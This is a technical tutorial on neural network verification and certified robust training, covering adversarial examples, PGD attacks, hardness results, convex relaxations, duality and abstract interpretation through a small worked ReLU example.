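# How neural network verification and certified robust training are connected

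## Robustness, verification and training: the basic terms

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently showed that someone who can alter the input slightly can often change that answer. Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that the alteration to an image can be too small to see on a display. Testing a network on many altered inputs is a poor safeguard because it gives no information about the untested ones.

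Neural network verification aims for a proof instead. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a limit on how much the input can change, and tries to prove that no change within that limit alters the network's answer. Certified training adjusts the network's weights so that such proofs succeed after training.

### Scores, margins and the worst case

Let $f(x)$ be the vector of scores (logits) for input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which alternate affine maps $z \mapsto Wz + b$ with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, applied to each coordinate. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, so that it returns the input unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, so that it returns zero.

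The perturbation set contains every input that the adversary may substitute for $x$. Usually it is a ball of radius $\epsilon$:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm determines the shape of the ball. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, $\ell_2$ measures the Euclidean distance, and $\ell_1$ measures the sum of the absolute changes. In two dimensions, the balls are a square, a disc and a diamond, respectively. Image benchmarks often use $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 2/255$ or $8/255$, which lets every colour value change by up to two or eight of its 255 brightness steps.

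For a rival class $j$, the margin is the lead of the correct class, $m_j(x') = f_y(x') - f_j(x')$. The worst-case margin is its smallest value over the perturbation set:

$$m_j^*(x) = \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m_j(x').$$

An input is robust if this number is positive for every rival class. Training works with losses and not with margins, so there is a matching quantity, the robust loss, which is the largest loss the adversary can cause:

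$$L^*(x, y) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y).$$

Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the worst-case margin and the robust loss are closely related. The cross-entropy loss equals $\log(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j})$, so it depends on the scores only through the margins and falls as they grow. With two classes there is only one margin, and the robust loss is exactly $\log(1 + e^{-m^*})$. With more classes, the margins $m_j$ may reach their minimums at different points of the set, and no such identity holds.

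The running example is a network with one input, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B. Its margin in favour of A is

$$m(x) = 1.5 - w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad w_1 = w_2 = 1.$$

A positive $m$ means class A. Suppose the input is 0, its correct class is A, and the radius is 1, so the perturbation set is the interval from −1 to 1. For $x \ge 0$ the second unit returns zero, so $m(x) = 1.5 - x$, which has a minimum of 0.5 at $x = 1$. For $x \le 0$ the first unit returns zero, so $m(x) = 1.5 + x$, which has the same minimum at $x = -1$. The exact worst-case margin is therefore 0.5, which is positive, so the input is robust. The loss at the unperturbed input is $\log(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.20$, and the robust loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.47$.

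### Attacks from one side, certificates from the other

The calculation above needed two cases. A real network has too many cases to check them all, so we instead compute lower and upper bounds on the worst-case margin, which are easier to get than the margin itself.

The upper number comes from an attack. Every point of the perturbation set, however someone found it, has a margin at least as large as the worst one. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD): take a step that raises the loss, move the result back into the perturbation set if it has left it, and repeat. The lower number comes from a certificate, which in most methods is a computed value $\underline{m}$ that provably does not exceed the worst-case margin. Together, with $x_{\text{adv}}$ for the point the attack returns,

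$$\underline{m} \;\le\; m^* \;\le\; m(x_{\text{adv}}).$$

If the right-hand number is negative, the attack has produced a counterexample and the input is not robust. If the left-hand number is positive, the input is robust against every possible attack. If zero lies between the two numbers, it remains unknown whether the input is robust. For losses the order reverses, so the loss at $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a lower bound on the robust loss and a certificate gives an upper bound. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in the survey *SoK* that an attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists would also be a perfect verifier, because its failure would prove that there is none.

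A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it also certifies every robust one. In the example, a method that returns a lower bound above 0 and at most 0.5 certifies the input correctly, even if the bound is not exact. A method that returns −0.5 is also sound, because −0.5 is a valid lower bound, but it does not certify the input. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, either the input is not robust or the bound is too loose. Some methods are sound only with high probability, say 99.9%, over their own random draws. Li and colleagues call these methods probabilistic and the rest deterministic.

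A network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and verifiability are logically independent, and give an example in each direction. Heavy data augmentation may produce a model that is hard to fool but offers no means of proving it. A linear classifier, by contrast, can be easy to verify but have little robustness. If its margin is $m(x) = a \cdot x + b$, the worst value over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ is exactly $m(x) - \epsilon\|a\|_1$, so the proof takes one line. But if the margins are small, that value becomes negative at tiny radii.

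A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Someone running a deployed network doesn't know the true label $y$ and has to use the predicted class instead, so the proof shows only that the prediction is stable. On a labelled test set, one can check both correctness and robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are robust at a stated radius, while certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has certified at that radius. Certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy, which cannot exceed accuracy under any particular attack on the same inputs within that radius.

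### Adversarial training

The natural way to obtain a robust network is to train on the robust loss. In 2018 Madry and colleagues stated this as a min–max problem over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big].$$

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so Madry's group used PGD to find a high-loss point and trained on the loss there, which is called adversarial training. Certified training keeps the outer minimisation but replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also says that adversarial training optimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training optimises an upper bound.

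The difference is large, because lowering a lower bound on the worst-case loss need not lower the worst-case loss itself. Suppose $w_1$ in the example is 2 instead of 1. The true worst case is now at $x = 1$, where the margin is −0.5 and the loss is about 0.97, so the input is no longer robust. If PGD starts at $x = -0.3$, it moves left, where the loss rises, and stops at $x = -1$ with a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, the loss at that point does not depend on $w_1$, so the training step does not correct the faulty weight. PGD also fails if it starts at the input 0, because common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero and the search never moves.

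A few random starts fix this in one dimension. With thousands of pixels they still help, but failing to find an adversarial example, however many times the search is run, doesn't prove that the network is robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the number of restarts among the factors that determine how well adversarial training works, along with the strength of the attack, the shape of the perturbation set and the capacity of the model.

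A network's accuracy under attack can be much higher than its certified accuracy, as De Palma (2026) shows in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. He trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used each as the teacher of a student network with the same architecture. The student was trained with a certified-training loss plus a term that pulls its internal features towards the teacher's. At $\epsilon = 2/255$, the teacher classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, and the student 70.71%. A branch-and-bound verifier, which splits the problem into cases, ran for up to 600 seconds per image and certified 1.2% of images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. At $8/255$, accuracy under attack was 41.62% for the teacher and 36.80% for the student, while certified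 accuracy was 0.0% and 35.8%.

The certified percentages cover only the first 500 test images, so they are not strictly comparable with the others, but sampling does not explain a gap of that size. The teacher's robust accuracy at $2/255$ lies between roughly 1% and 73%, and neither the attack nor the verifier could narrow that range, so the gap does not show that the teacher is fragile. For small networks, by contrast, Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness in models trained with strong empirical defences, though most incomplete verifiers cannot. The student gained mainly provability over its teacher, in exchange for some accuracy on clean images (81.55% against 88.23% at the smaller radius).

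### Why exact verification is hard

Ten minutes of computing is a lot for one small image, and there are theoretical reasons to expect verification to be slow. Once we fix which ReLU units are active, the network is an affine function and linear programming finds the minimum quickly. The difficulty is that $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that no fast verification method is likely to work in general. They studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies all of a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. If the output constraints describe a wrong answer, such an input is a counterexample. They claimed that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that found one in polynomial time whenever one exists could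 also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think impossible.

The argument encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. For terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$ with values 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs over all clauses is the number of satisfied clauses.

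The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Network inputs are real numbers, and the construction that Katz and colleagues used to force them close to 0 or 1 also allows every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$, whose maximum on the interval from 0 to 1 is ½, reached only at the endpoints. They also supplied a missing step in the proof that solutions can be checked quickly.

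Their stronger theorem is that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer, one output and separate limits on each input. This result translates directly into robustness. For a formula with $v$ variables, the total is the sum of the new expression over all the variables, minus $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ for every clause. When each variable ranges from 0 to 1, the total never exceeds $v/2$, and it reaches $v/2$ exactly at a satisfying assignment. If the margin is defined as $v/2$ minus this total, it is positive on the whole box if and only if the formula has no solution. The box is an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ½ around its centre, so a fast complete verifier for such shallow networks would also decide 3-SAT.

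*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on how closely a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Let $r_0$ be that distance (1.5 in the example network with both weights at 1, where the margin reaches zero) and let $r$ be a radius that an algorithm certifies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio $r_0/r$ within $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ for every ReLU network with $n$ neurons. The proof encodes set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the given sets as possible. Each set becomes an input coordinate, and the distance to the nearest adversarial example tracks the number of sets needed. The theorem therefore concerns the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes to the coordinates. It does not cover $\ell_\infty$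 balls, and it limits approximations of the radius, not of the margin at a fixed radius.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also showed that going through the network's linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm.

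These theorems all concern worst-case networks, and networks used in practice can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Checking all $2^{300}$ cases would be infeasible, but their algorithm could ignore many of the units during the search. The difficulty depends largely on how many units are unstable, meaning that their input can be either negative or positive within the perturbation set. Only unstable units require a case distinction, and Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. In the example, both units are unstable at input 0 and radius 1. At input 0.5 and radius 0.25, neither is, so the margin is $1.5 - x$ and one evaluation at $x = 0.75$ gives the exact worst case of 0.75. The number of unstable units depends on the input,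 the radius and the weights, so training can change it.

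## The shared form: a bound on the worst case

Finding the exact worst-case margin of a large network takes too long to do at every training step, so a verifier used in training computes a provable lower bound instead. Three facts, each with a proof of a few lines, connect this bound to training. Minimising the margin over a set that contains the true feasible set gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. Lower bounds on the margins give an upper bound on the robust loss. When the lower bound comes from a dual problem, a single minimisation bounds the min–max problem of robust training.

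### Enlarging the set

Let $S$ be the set of values that the neurons of the last hidden layer can take together while the input ranges over the perturbation set. The margin is an affine function of these values, $m = c^\top z + d$. If a set $T$ contains $S$, then

$$\min_{z \in T} (c^\top z + d) \;\le\; \min_{z \in S} (c^\top z + d) = m^*.$$

Because $T$ contains $S$, the point of $S$ with the smallest margin is also in $T$, so the minimum margin over $T$ cannot be higher than the minimum over $S$. A positive minimum over $T$ therefore certifies the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes certification by relaxation this way, where $S$ is the set of possible network outputs and $T$ is a convex set around it.

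In the running example, the margin is $1.5 - w_1 a_1 - w_2 a_2$, where $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. As $x$ goes from −1 to 1, the pair $(a_1, a_2)$ moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$ and then to $(1,0)$, so the set $S$ is an L made of two line segments. One choice for $T$ is the unit square, which lets both values range from 0 to 1 independently. With both weights equal to 1, the minimum margin over the square is −0.5, at the corner $(1,1)$. No input produces that corner, because $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive. Another choice is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, over which the minimum is 0.5, the exact worst-case margin.

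This triangle is the convex hull of $S$, the smallest convex set that contains it. An affine function has the same minimum over a set and over its convex hull, so replacing $S$ with its hull does not loosen the bound. But minimising over the hull is as hard as exact verification, so practical methods use a larger set that is easier to handle.

Sometimes the larger set still gives the exact answer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed a relaxation that replaces the neuron values with a matrix of their products. Such a matrix has rank one, and dropping this requirement leaves a convex problem. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a least-squares version of the attack problem and proved that the resulting certificate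 is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. He explained why it is usually not exact for several layers.

A verifier can also cut the perturbation set into pieces and bound each piece separately. The smallest of these bounds holds for the whole set, and Anderson and colleagues note that convex relaxations tend to tighten as the pieces shrink. In the example, cutting at $x = 0$ gives two halves, each with one active and one inactive unit. The smallest box around each half of the L is the line segment itself, so the box bound rises from −0.5 to the exact 0.5.

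The set $T$ can contain functions instead of neuron values. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A Lipschitz bound holds for every function with the same constant and the same value at $x$. Randomised smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier, which returns the most probable answer of a base classifier when random noise is added to the input. Its certificate holds for every base classifier with the same class probabilities under noise at $x$. In both cases the actual function belongs to a larger family, so the worst case over the family is at least as bad as the function's own worst case.

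| Method | The true object | What the method allows instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Combinations of neuron values that some input produces | Every combination within separate limits for each neuron |
| Linear relaxation | The exact output of each unstable ReLU unit | Any output in a triangle around the graph of ReLU |
| Semidefinite relaxation | A rank-one matrix of products of neuron values | A positive semidefinite matrix of any rank |
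| Lipschitz bound | The margin as a function of the input | Every function with the same value at $x$ and no larger Lipschitz constant |
| Randomised smoothing | The base classifier | Every base classifier with the same class probabilities under noise at $x$ |

### From margins to the loss

Suppose a verifier has a lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ for the margin over each rival class $j$. For every $x'$ in the perturbation set, $m_j(x') \ge \underline{m}_j$. Cross-entropy falls as any margin rises, so putting the lower bounds in place of the margins can only increase it. This holds for every $x'$, including the one with the largest loss:

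$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the certified loss. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, stated the result for any monotonic loss that stays the same when all scores shift by the same amount. Margins are enough to compute such a loss, because subtracting the correct class's score from every score leaves zero for the correct class and $-m_j$ for each rival. Besides cross-entropy, the result covers the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For that loss, the bound equals the number of inputs without a certificate, and their share is an upper limit on the error rate under any attack within the radius.

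With more than two classes, the certified loss can exceed the robust loss even if every $\underline{m}_j$ is exact. Take a linear classifier with three classes whose two margins are $2 - x$ and $2 + x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Both margins have a minimum of 1, but they reach it at opposite ends of the interval. The certified loss is $\log(1 + 2e^{-1}) \approx 0.55$, while the robust loss is only $\log(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-3}) \approx 0.35$, because no single input minimises both margins. Some implementations make the bound a little looser by bounding scores instead of margins. They subtract the rival class's highest possible score from the correct class's lowest possible score, and these may also occur at different inputs.

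### Weak duality

The bound so far requires the minimum over $T$, and solving an optimisation problem for every training example and every rival class is slow. Duality removes the need to solve it exactly. Suppose linear inequalities $Az \le b$ describe $T$. Take any vector $\lambda \ge 0$ with $A^\top \lambda = -c$. Then for every $z$ in $T$,

$$c^\top z = -\lambda^\top A z \;\ge\; -\lambda^\top b,$$

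because $Az \le b$ and no entry of $\lambda$ is negative. The number $d - b^\top \lambda$ is therefore a lower bound on the margin, whichever feasible $\lambda$ produced it. This is weak duality. Searching for the best $\lambda$ is the dual problem, and for a linear program with a finite minimum its optimum equals the minimum over $T$. A better $\lambda$ can thus bring the bound up to that minimum but no further, and the difference between that minimum and $m^*$ remains.

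For the triangle in the example, one multiplier $\lambda$ is enough. If $\lambda$ is at least as large as both weights, then $w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 \le \lambda(a_1 + a_2) \le \lambda$, so the margin is at least $1.5 - \lambda$. With both weights equal to 1, the best choice is $\lambda = 1$, which gives 0.5. Setting $\lambda = 1.2$ gives 0.3, which still certifies the input, while $\lambda = 2$ gives −0.5, the same bound as the square. For any non-negative weights, $\lambda = w_1 + w_2$ reproduces the square's bound. A value of $\lambda = 0.9$ is not feasible, and the bound it would give, 0.6, is higher than the true worst-case margin.

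Now let the weights vary too. Write $D_{ij}(\theta, \lambda_{ij})$ for the dual bound on example $i$ and rival class $j$, and let each $\lambda_{ij}$ range over its feasible values. Then

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x'), y_i) \;\le\; \min_{\theta, \lambda} \sum_i \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y_i} e^{-D_{ij}(\theta, \lambda_{ij})}\Big).$$

To see this, take weights and multipliers that minimise the right-hand side. At those weights, each robust loss is at most the corresponding certified loss, so the sum on the left is at most the sum on the right. Minimising the left-hand sum over all weights cannot increase it.

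The right-hand side has no inner maximisation. Adversarial training minimises the loss over the weights while the attack maximises it over the inputs, so an attack that stops too early underestimates the worst-case loss. Here, training minimises the same quantity over both the weights and the multipliers. Stopping the search for multipliers too early overestimates the worst-case loss, which is safe. In the faulty network with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, which adversarial training could leave uncorrected, the best multiplier, $\lambda = 2$, gives a bound of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97. If $\lambda$ follows the larger weight, the derivative of this loss with respect to $w_1$ is about 0.62, so a gradient step lowers $w_1$, the weight at fault.

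Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained this way on networks with one hidden layer. Their certificate came from a semidefinite relaxation, and they optimised it jointly with the weights. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the test error above 35%. In concurrent work, Wong and Kolter used a linear relaxation, which also applies to deep networks, and proved a limit of 5.8% for the same attacks. They showed that the dual of their relaxation is itself a network, much like the one that computes gradients, with one free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable unit. Any value in that range gives a valid bound, so they set these numbers by a formula instead of optimising them. The range does not depend on the weights, so a gradient step can never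 make a value infeasible, whereas the $\lambda$ of the example becomes infeasible as soon as a weight grows past it.

Raghunathan and colleagues called their certificate an adaptive regulariser, and a linear model shows why the name fits. For two classes, a linear margin $a \cdot x + b$ and an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the robust loss is exactly

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-m(x) + \epsilon\|a\|_1}\big).$$

Training on the worst-case bound puts a penalty inside the loss on the size of the weights. This link between robustness and regularisation is older than deep learning. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1997 result by El Ghaoui and Lebret that regularised least squares has the same solution as a robust optimisation problem. In a deep network, the penalty depends on the input and changes as the weights change.

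### The same argument in abstract interpretation

Researchers in programming languages reached the same bounds through abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977. It proves properties of a program for all its inputs at once by computing with descriptions of sets instead of individual values. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, treat a neural network as the program. A precondition $\varphi$ describes the inputs of interest, a postcondition $\psi$ describes the acceptable outputs, and the verifier must prove that $f(\varphi) \subseteq \psi$. For robustness, $\varphi$ is the perturbation set, and $\psi$ contains the score vectors in which the correct class has the highest score.

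An abstract domain supplies the set descriptions. The simplest is the box domain, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Let $\gamma(s)$ be the set of points that a description $s$ represents. For each layer $h$ the verifier has an abstract transformer $h^\#$, which turns a description of the layer's inputs into a description of its outputs. The transformer is sound if it never loses a reachable point:

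$$h(\gamma(s)) \subseteq \gamma(h^\#(s)) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The whole verifier is sound because the step for each layer is sound. Suppose $\gamma(s_i)$ contains every value that layer $i$ can produce. Applying the next layer to those values gives a subset of $h_{i+1}(\gamma(s_i))$, which lies inside $\gamma(h_{i+1}^\#(s_i))$ because $h_{i+1}^\#$ is sound. The first description contains the perturbation set, so by induction the last one contains every reachable output. The last description serves as $T$, and if it lies inside $\psi$, the proof is complete.

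This view helps locate where a bound becomes loose. In the example, the first affine layer maps $x$ to the pair $(x, -x)$, so the reachable pairs form a diagonal line segment. The smallest box around this segment is the full square from −1 to 1 in both directions. The ReLU layer maps that square onto the unit square with no further loss. All the looseness therefore comes from the affine layer, because a box cannot represent the fact that one value is the negative of the other. Richer domains such as zonotopes, which are affine images of boxes, can represent such dependencies but require more computation.

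In 2018 Mirman and colleagues used abstract domains for training, including the box and a hybrid zonotope. Singh and colleagues describe the general recipe, which is to define a loss on the verifier's output that measures how far the network is from satisfying the property, then update the weights by differentiating through the verifier's code. The two traditions share specific relaxations as well as a style of argument. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) point out that the zonotope analyser DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation and to the fast linear bounds of Weng and colleagues.

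### Two ways to lower the certified loss

With two classes, the certified loss depends on the true worst-case margin $m^*$ and the relaxation gap $g = m^* - \underline{m}$:

$$\log(1 + e^{-(m^* - g)}) = \underbrace{\log(1 + e^{-m^*})}_{\text{robust loss}} + E, \qquad 0 \le E \le g.$$

The limits on the excess $E$ hold because the slope of $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is always between −1 and 0. Training on the certified loss can lower the robust loss or the excess, and the certified loss gives neither priority. With more than two classes, the excess also includes the effect of minimising each margin separately.

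When the weights in the example are non-negative, the true worst-case margin is 1.5 minus the larger weight. The square's bound is 1.5 minus the sum of the weights, so the relaxation gap is the smaller weight. At $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, the worst-case margin is −0.5 and the bound is −1.5. Lowering $w_2$ to 0 closes the gap, but the input is still not robust. Lowering $w_1$ to 1 instead makes the input robust, although the bound of −0.5 is too loose to prove it. Gradient descent on the square's bound lowers both weights at the same rate.

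Both parts shrank in Wong and Kolter's experiments. For each network, they reported the error under a projected gradient descent attack and the error bound from their certificate. The true robust error lies between the two. On a data set of human activity recordings, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the true robust error was between 63.82% and 81.56% after standard training and between 21.52% and 21.90% after certified training. It fell by at least 41 percentage points, and the uncertainty about it fell from almost 18 points to less than half a point. Error on unperturbed inputs rose from 4.95% to 7.80%.

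Adversarial training narrows the gap much less. Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with projected gradient descent at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and it withstood the attack on 91.0% of the test images. The most successful of five relaxations certified 11.9%. Training the same architecture with each relaxation gave certified rates between 69.8% and 86.8%. The gap therefore depends on both the relaxation and the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues observed that earlier relaxations were loose on networks that had not been trained against them, and they designed their semidefinite relaxation to give useful bounds on such networks.

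Closing the gap can lower accuracy because it constrains the weights in ways that robustness does not require. Singh and colleagues warn that training with an imprecise verifier can regularise a network too strongly and significantly reduce its standard accuracy.

### Tighter relaxations have better optima

If a loose bound puts unnecessary demands on the weights, a tighter one should allow better networks. Jovanović and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. Let $\mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r)$ be the share of a fixed, finite set of labelled examples that relaxation $r$ certifies at radius $\epsilon$ for a network with weights $\theta$. They call $r_1$ strictly tighter than $r_2$ if each of its bounds is strictly tighter, which implies that $r_1$ certifies every example that $r_2$ certifies, on any network. Then

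$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r_1) \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r_2).$$

To prove this, let $\theta_2$ be weights for this architecture that maximize the number of examples $r_2$ certifies. At these weights, $r_1$ certifies at least as many, so $\mathrm{CR}(\theta_2, \epsilon, r_2) \le \mathrm{CR}(\theta_2, \epsilon, r_1)$. With its own best weights, $r_1$ certifies at least as many examples as it does at $\theta_2$, and therefore at least as many as $r_2$ can at any weights.

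The inequality in the theorem can be strict. Suppose the example network has three training inputs, all with radius 1: 0 with class A, and −3 and 3 with class B. Around 3 the input ranges from 2 to 4, so the first unit is active and the second is inactive. Class B wins throughout this range only if $1.5 - 2w_1$ is negative, which requires $w_1 > 0.75$. By symmetry, the input −3 requires $w_2 > 0.75$. Certifying the input 0 with the square requires $w_1 + w_2 < 1.5$, which contradicts the other two conditions. With the triangle, both weights only have to be below 1.5, so $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ satisfies all the conditions. The best certified share is therefore 3 out of 3 with the triangle and 2 out of 3 with the square, for instance at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. The network at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ is robust on all three inputs, but no training method that relies on the square can certify it on all three.

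The theorem compares optima and assumes that the optimiser finds them. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them, and it minimises a certified loss rather than the number of uncertified examples. In one experiment on MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues certified 83.7% of the images after training with the hybrid zonotope relaxation, against 86.8% with interval bound propagation, although the hybrid zonotope is strictly tighter. The theorem also covers few pairs of relaxations. For most pairs, there is no proof that one is strictly tighter than the other, only consistent experience that it usually certifies more. Finally, the theorem applies to a fixed set of examples, so it does not guarantee that weights chosen on a training set will do better on new inputs.

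### Is the shared form trivial?

Every sound bound enlarges a set in some sense, so that fact alone cannot explain why one method works better than another. The enlargement follows from soundness. If a sound verifier reports a number $\underline{m}$ for the worst-case margin, that number must be a lower bound, so the set $T$ of all points with a margin of at least $\underline{m}$ contains $S$.

This criticism is right about set enlargement alone, but a sound verifier may still be useless for training. A complete solver such as Reluplex (Katz et al.) returns yes or no, so its verdict is a step function of the weights. In the example, the verdict changes when the larger weight crosses 1.5 and is constant everywhere else, so at $w_1 = 2$ its derivative is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. A solver that returned the exact margin would avoid this problem, but it would require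 an NP-hard computation for each example at each training step. Wong and Kolter considered exact methods too computationally demanding to build into training, and even their own method made training on MNIST take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as usual.

A bound used for training must be differentiable as well as sound. Such a bound has a value for every network, including those it cannot certify, and its gradient shows which weights to change. Duality also helps because a rough choice of multipliers still gives a valid bound, so a training step need not solve any optimisation problem to completion. Duality is not strictly necessary, though. Interval bound propagation computes its limits directly in one forward pass, without using the fact that the square's bound corresponds to $\lambda = w_1 + w_2$.

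Some relaxations have bounds that can jump when a weight changes slightly. Jovanović and colleagues proved that this is true of the hybrid zonotope and of CROWN, a linear relaxation that chooses its lower limits adaptively, but that the bounds of interval bound propagation and DeepZ are continuous in the weights.

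## Convex relaxations and their duals

A ReLU network is affine except at its unstable units, so a convex relaxation can keep the affine layers unchanged and replace each unstable unit with a convex region containing its graph. Minimising the margin is then a linear program. Evaluating the dual of this program takes only a few extra passes through the network, which is fast enough for training.

### The triangle relaxation

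Let $\hat z$ be the input of a ReLU unit and $z = \max(0, \hat z)$ its output. Suppose $\hat z$ stays between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ over the perturbation set. The graph of the unit then consists of two line segments, one from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and one from $(0,0)$ to $(u, u)$, and the smallest convex set around them is the triangle with these three corners. Two of its sides lie on the graph itself. The third is the chord from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, and the graph lies below it because ReLU is convex:

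$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u}{u - l}(\hat z - l).$$

The triangle is loosest at $\hat z = 0$, where the true output is 0 but the chord allows values up to $-ul/(u-l)$. For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, this upper bound is 0.5. The triangle shrinks as the limits get closer together. A stable unit needs no triangle because its output is always $\hat z$ or always 0.

Every neuron value is a variable in the linear program. Its constraints are the affine equations, the limits on the input and three inequalities for each unstable unit. Wong and Kolter note that Ehlers had already used this relaxation in 2017, as a step inside an exact solver.

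In the running example, both units have inputs between −1 and 1, so their chords are

$$a_1 \le \frac{1 + x}{2}, \qquad a_2 \le \frac{1 - x}{2}.$$

The two right-hand sides sum to 1 for every $x$, so $1.5 - a_1 - a_2$ is at least 0.5, which is the exact worst-case margin. Each unit alone may be wrong by up to 0.5, but the two units cannot both reach their maximum at the same $x$. The linear program is also exact for any other non-negative weights.

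### The dual as a backward pass

To avoid solving linear programs during training, Wong and Kolter write down a good dual solution directly. Number the layers so that $z_1$ is the perturbed input, $\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i$, and the margin is $c^\top \hat z_k$. Give each affine equation a vector of multipliers $\nu_{i+1}$ and add

$$\nu_{i+1}^\top(\hat z_{i+1} - W_i z_i - b_i)$$

to the margin. At any feasible point this adds zero. If we now minimise the sum without enforcing the affine equations, the result cannot exceed the minimum of the linear program, whatever the multipliers are. And without those equations nothing connects one unit to another, so the minimisation splits into small separate problems. Write $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$.

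The output $\hat z_k$ has no bounds of its own and appears with coefficient $c + \nu_k$, so the minimum is $-\infty$ unless $\nu_k = -c$.

Each hidden unit contributes the minimum of $\nu \hat z - \hat\nu z$. If the unit is active, $z = \hat z$, and setting $\nu = \hat\nu$ makes the term vanish. If it is inactive, $\nu = 0$ does. If it is unstable, the pair $(\hat z, z)$ ranges over the triangle, and a linear function on a triangle has its minimum at a corner:

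$$\min\big(\nu l,\; 0,\; u(\nu - \hat\nu)\big).$$

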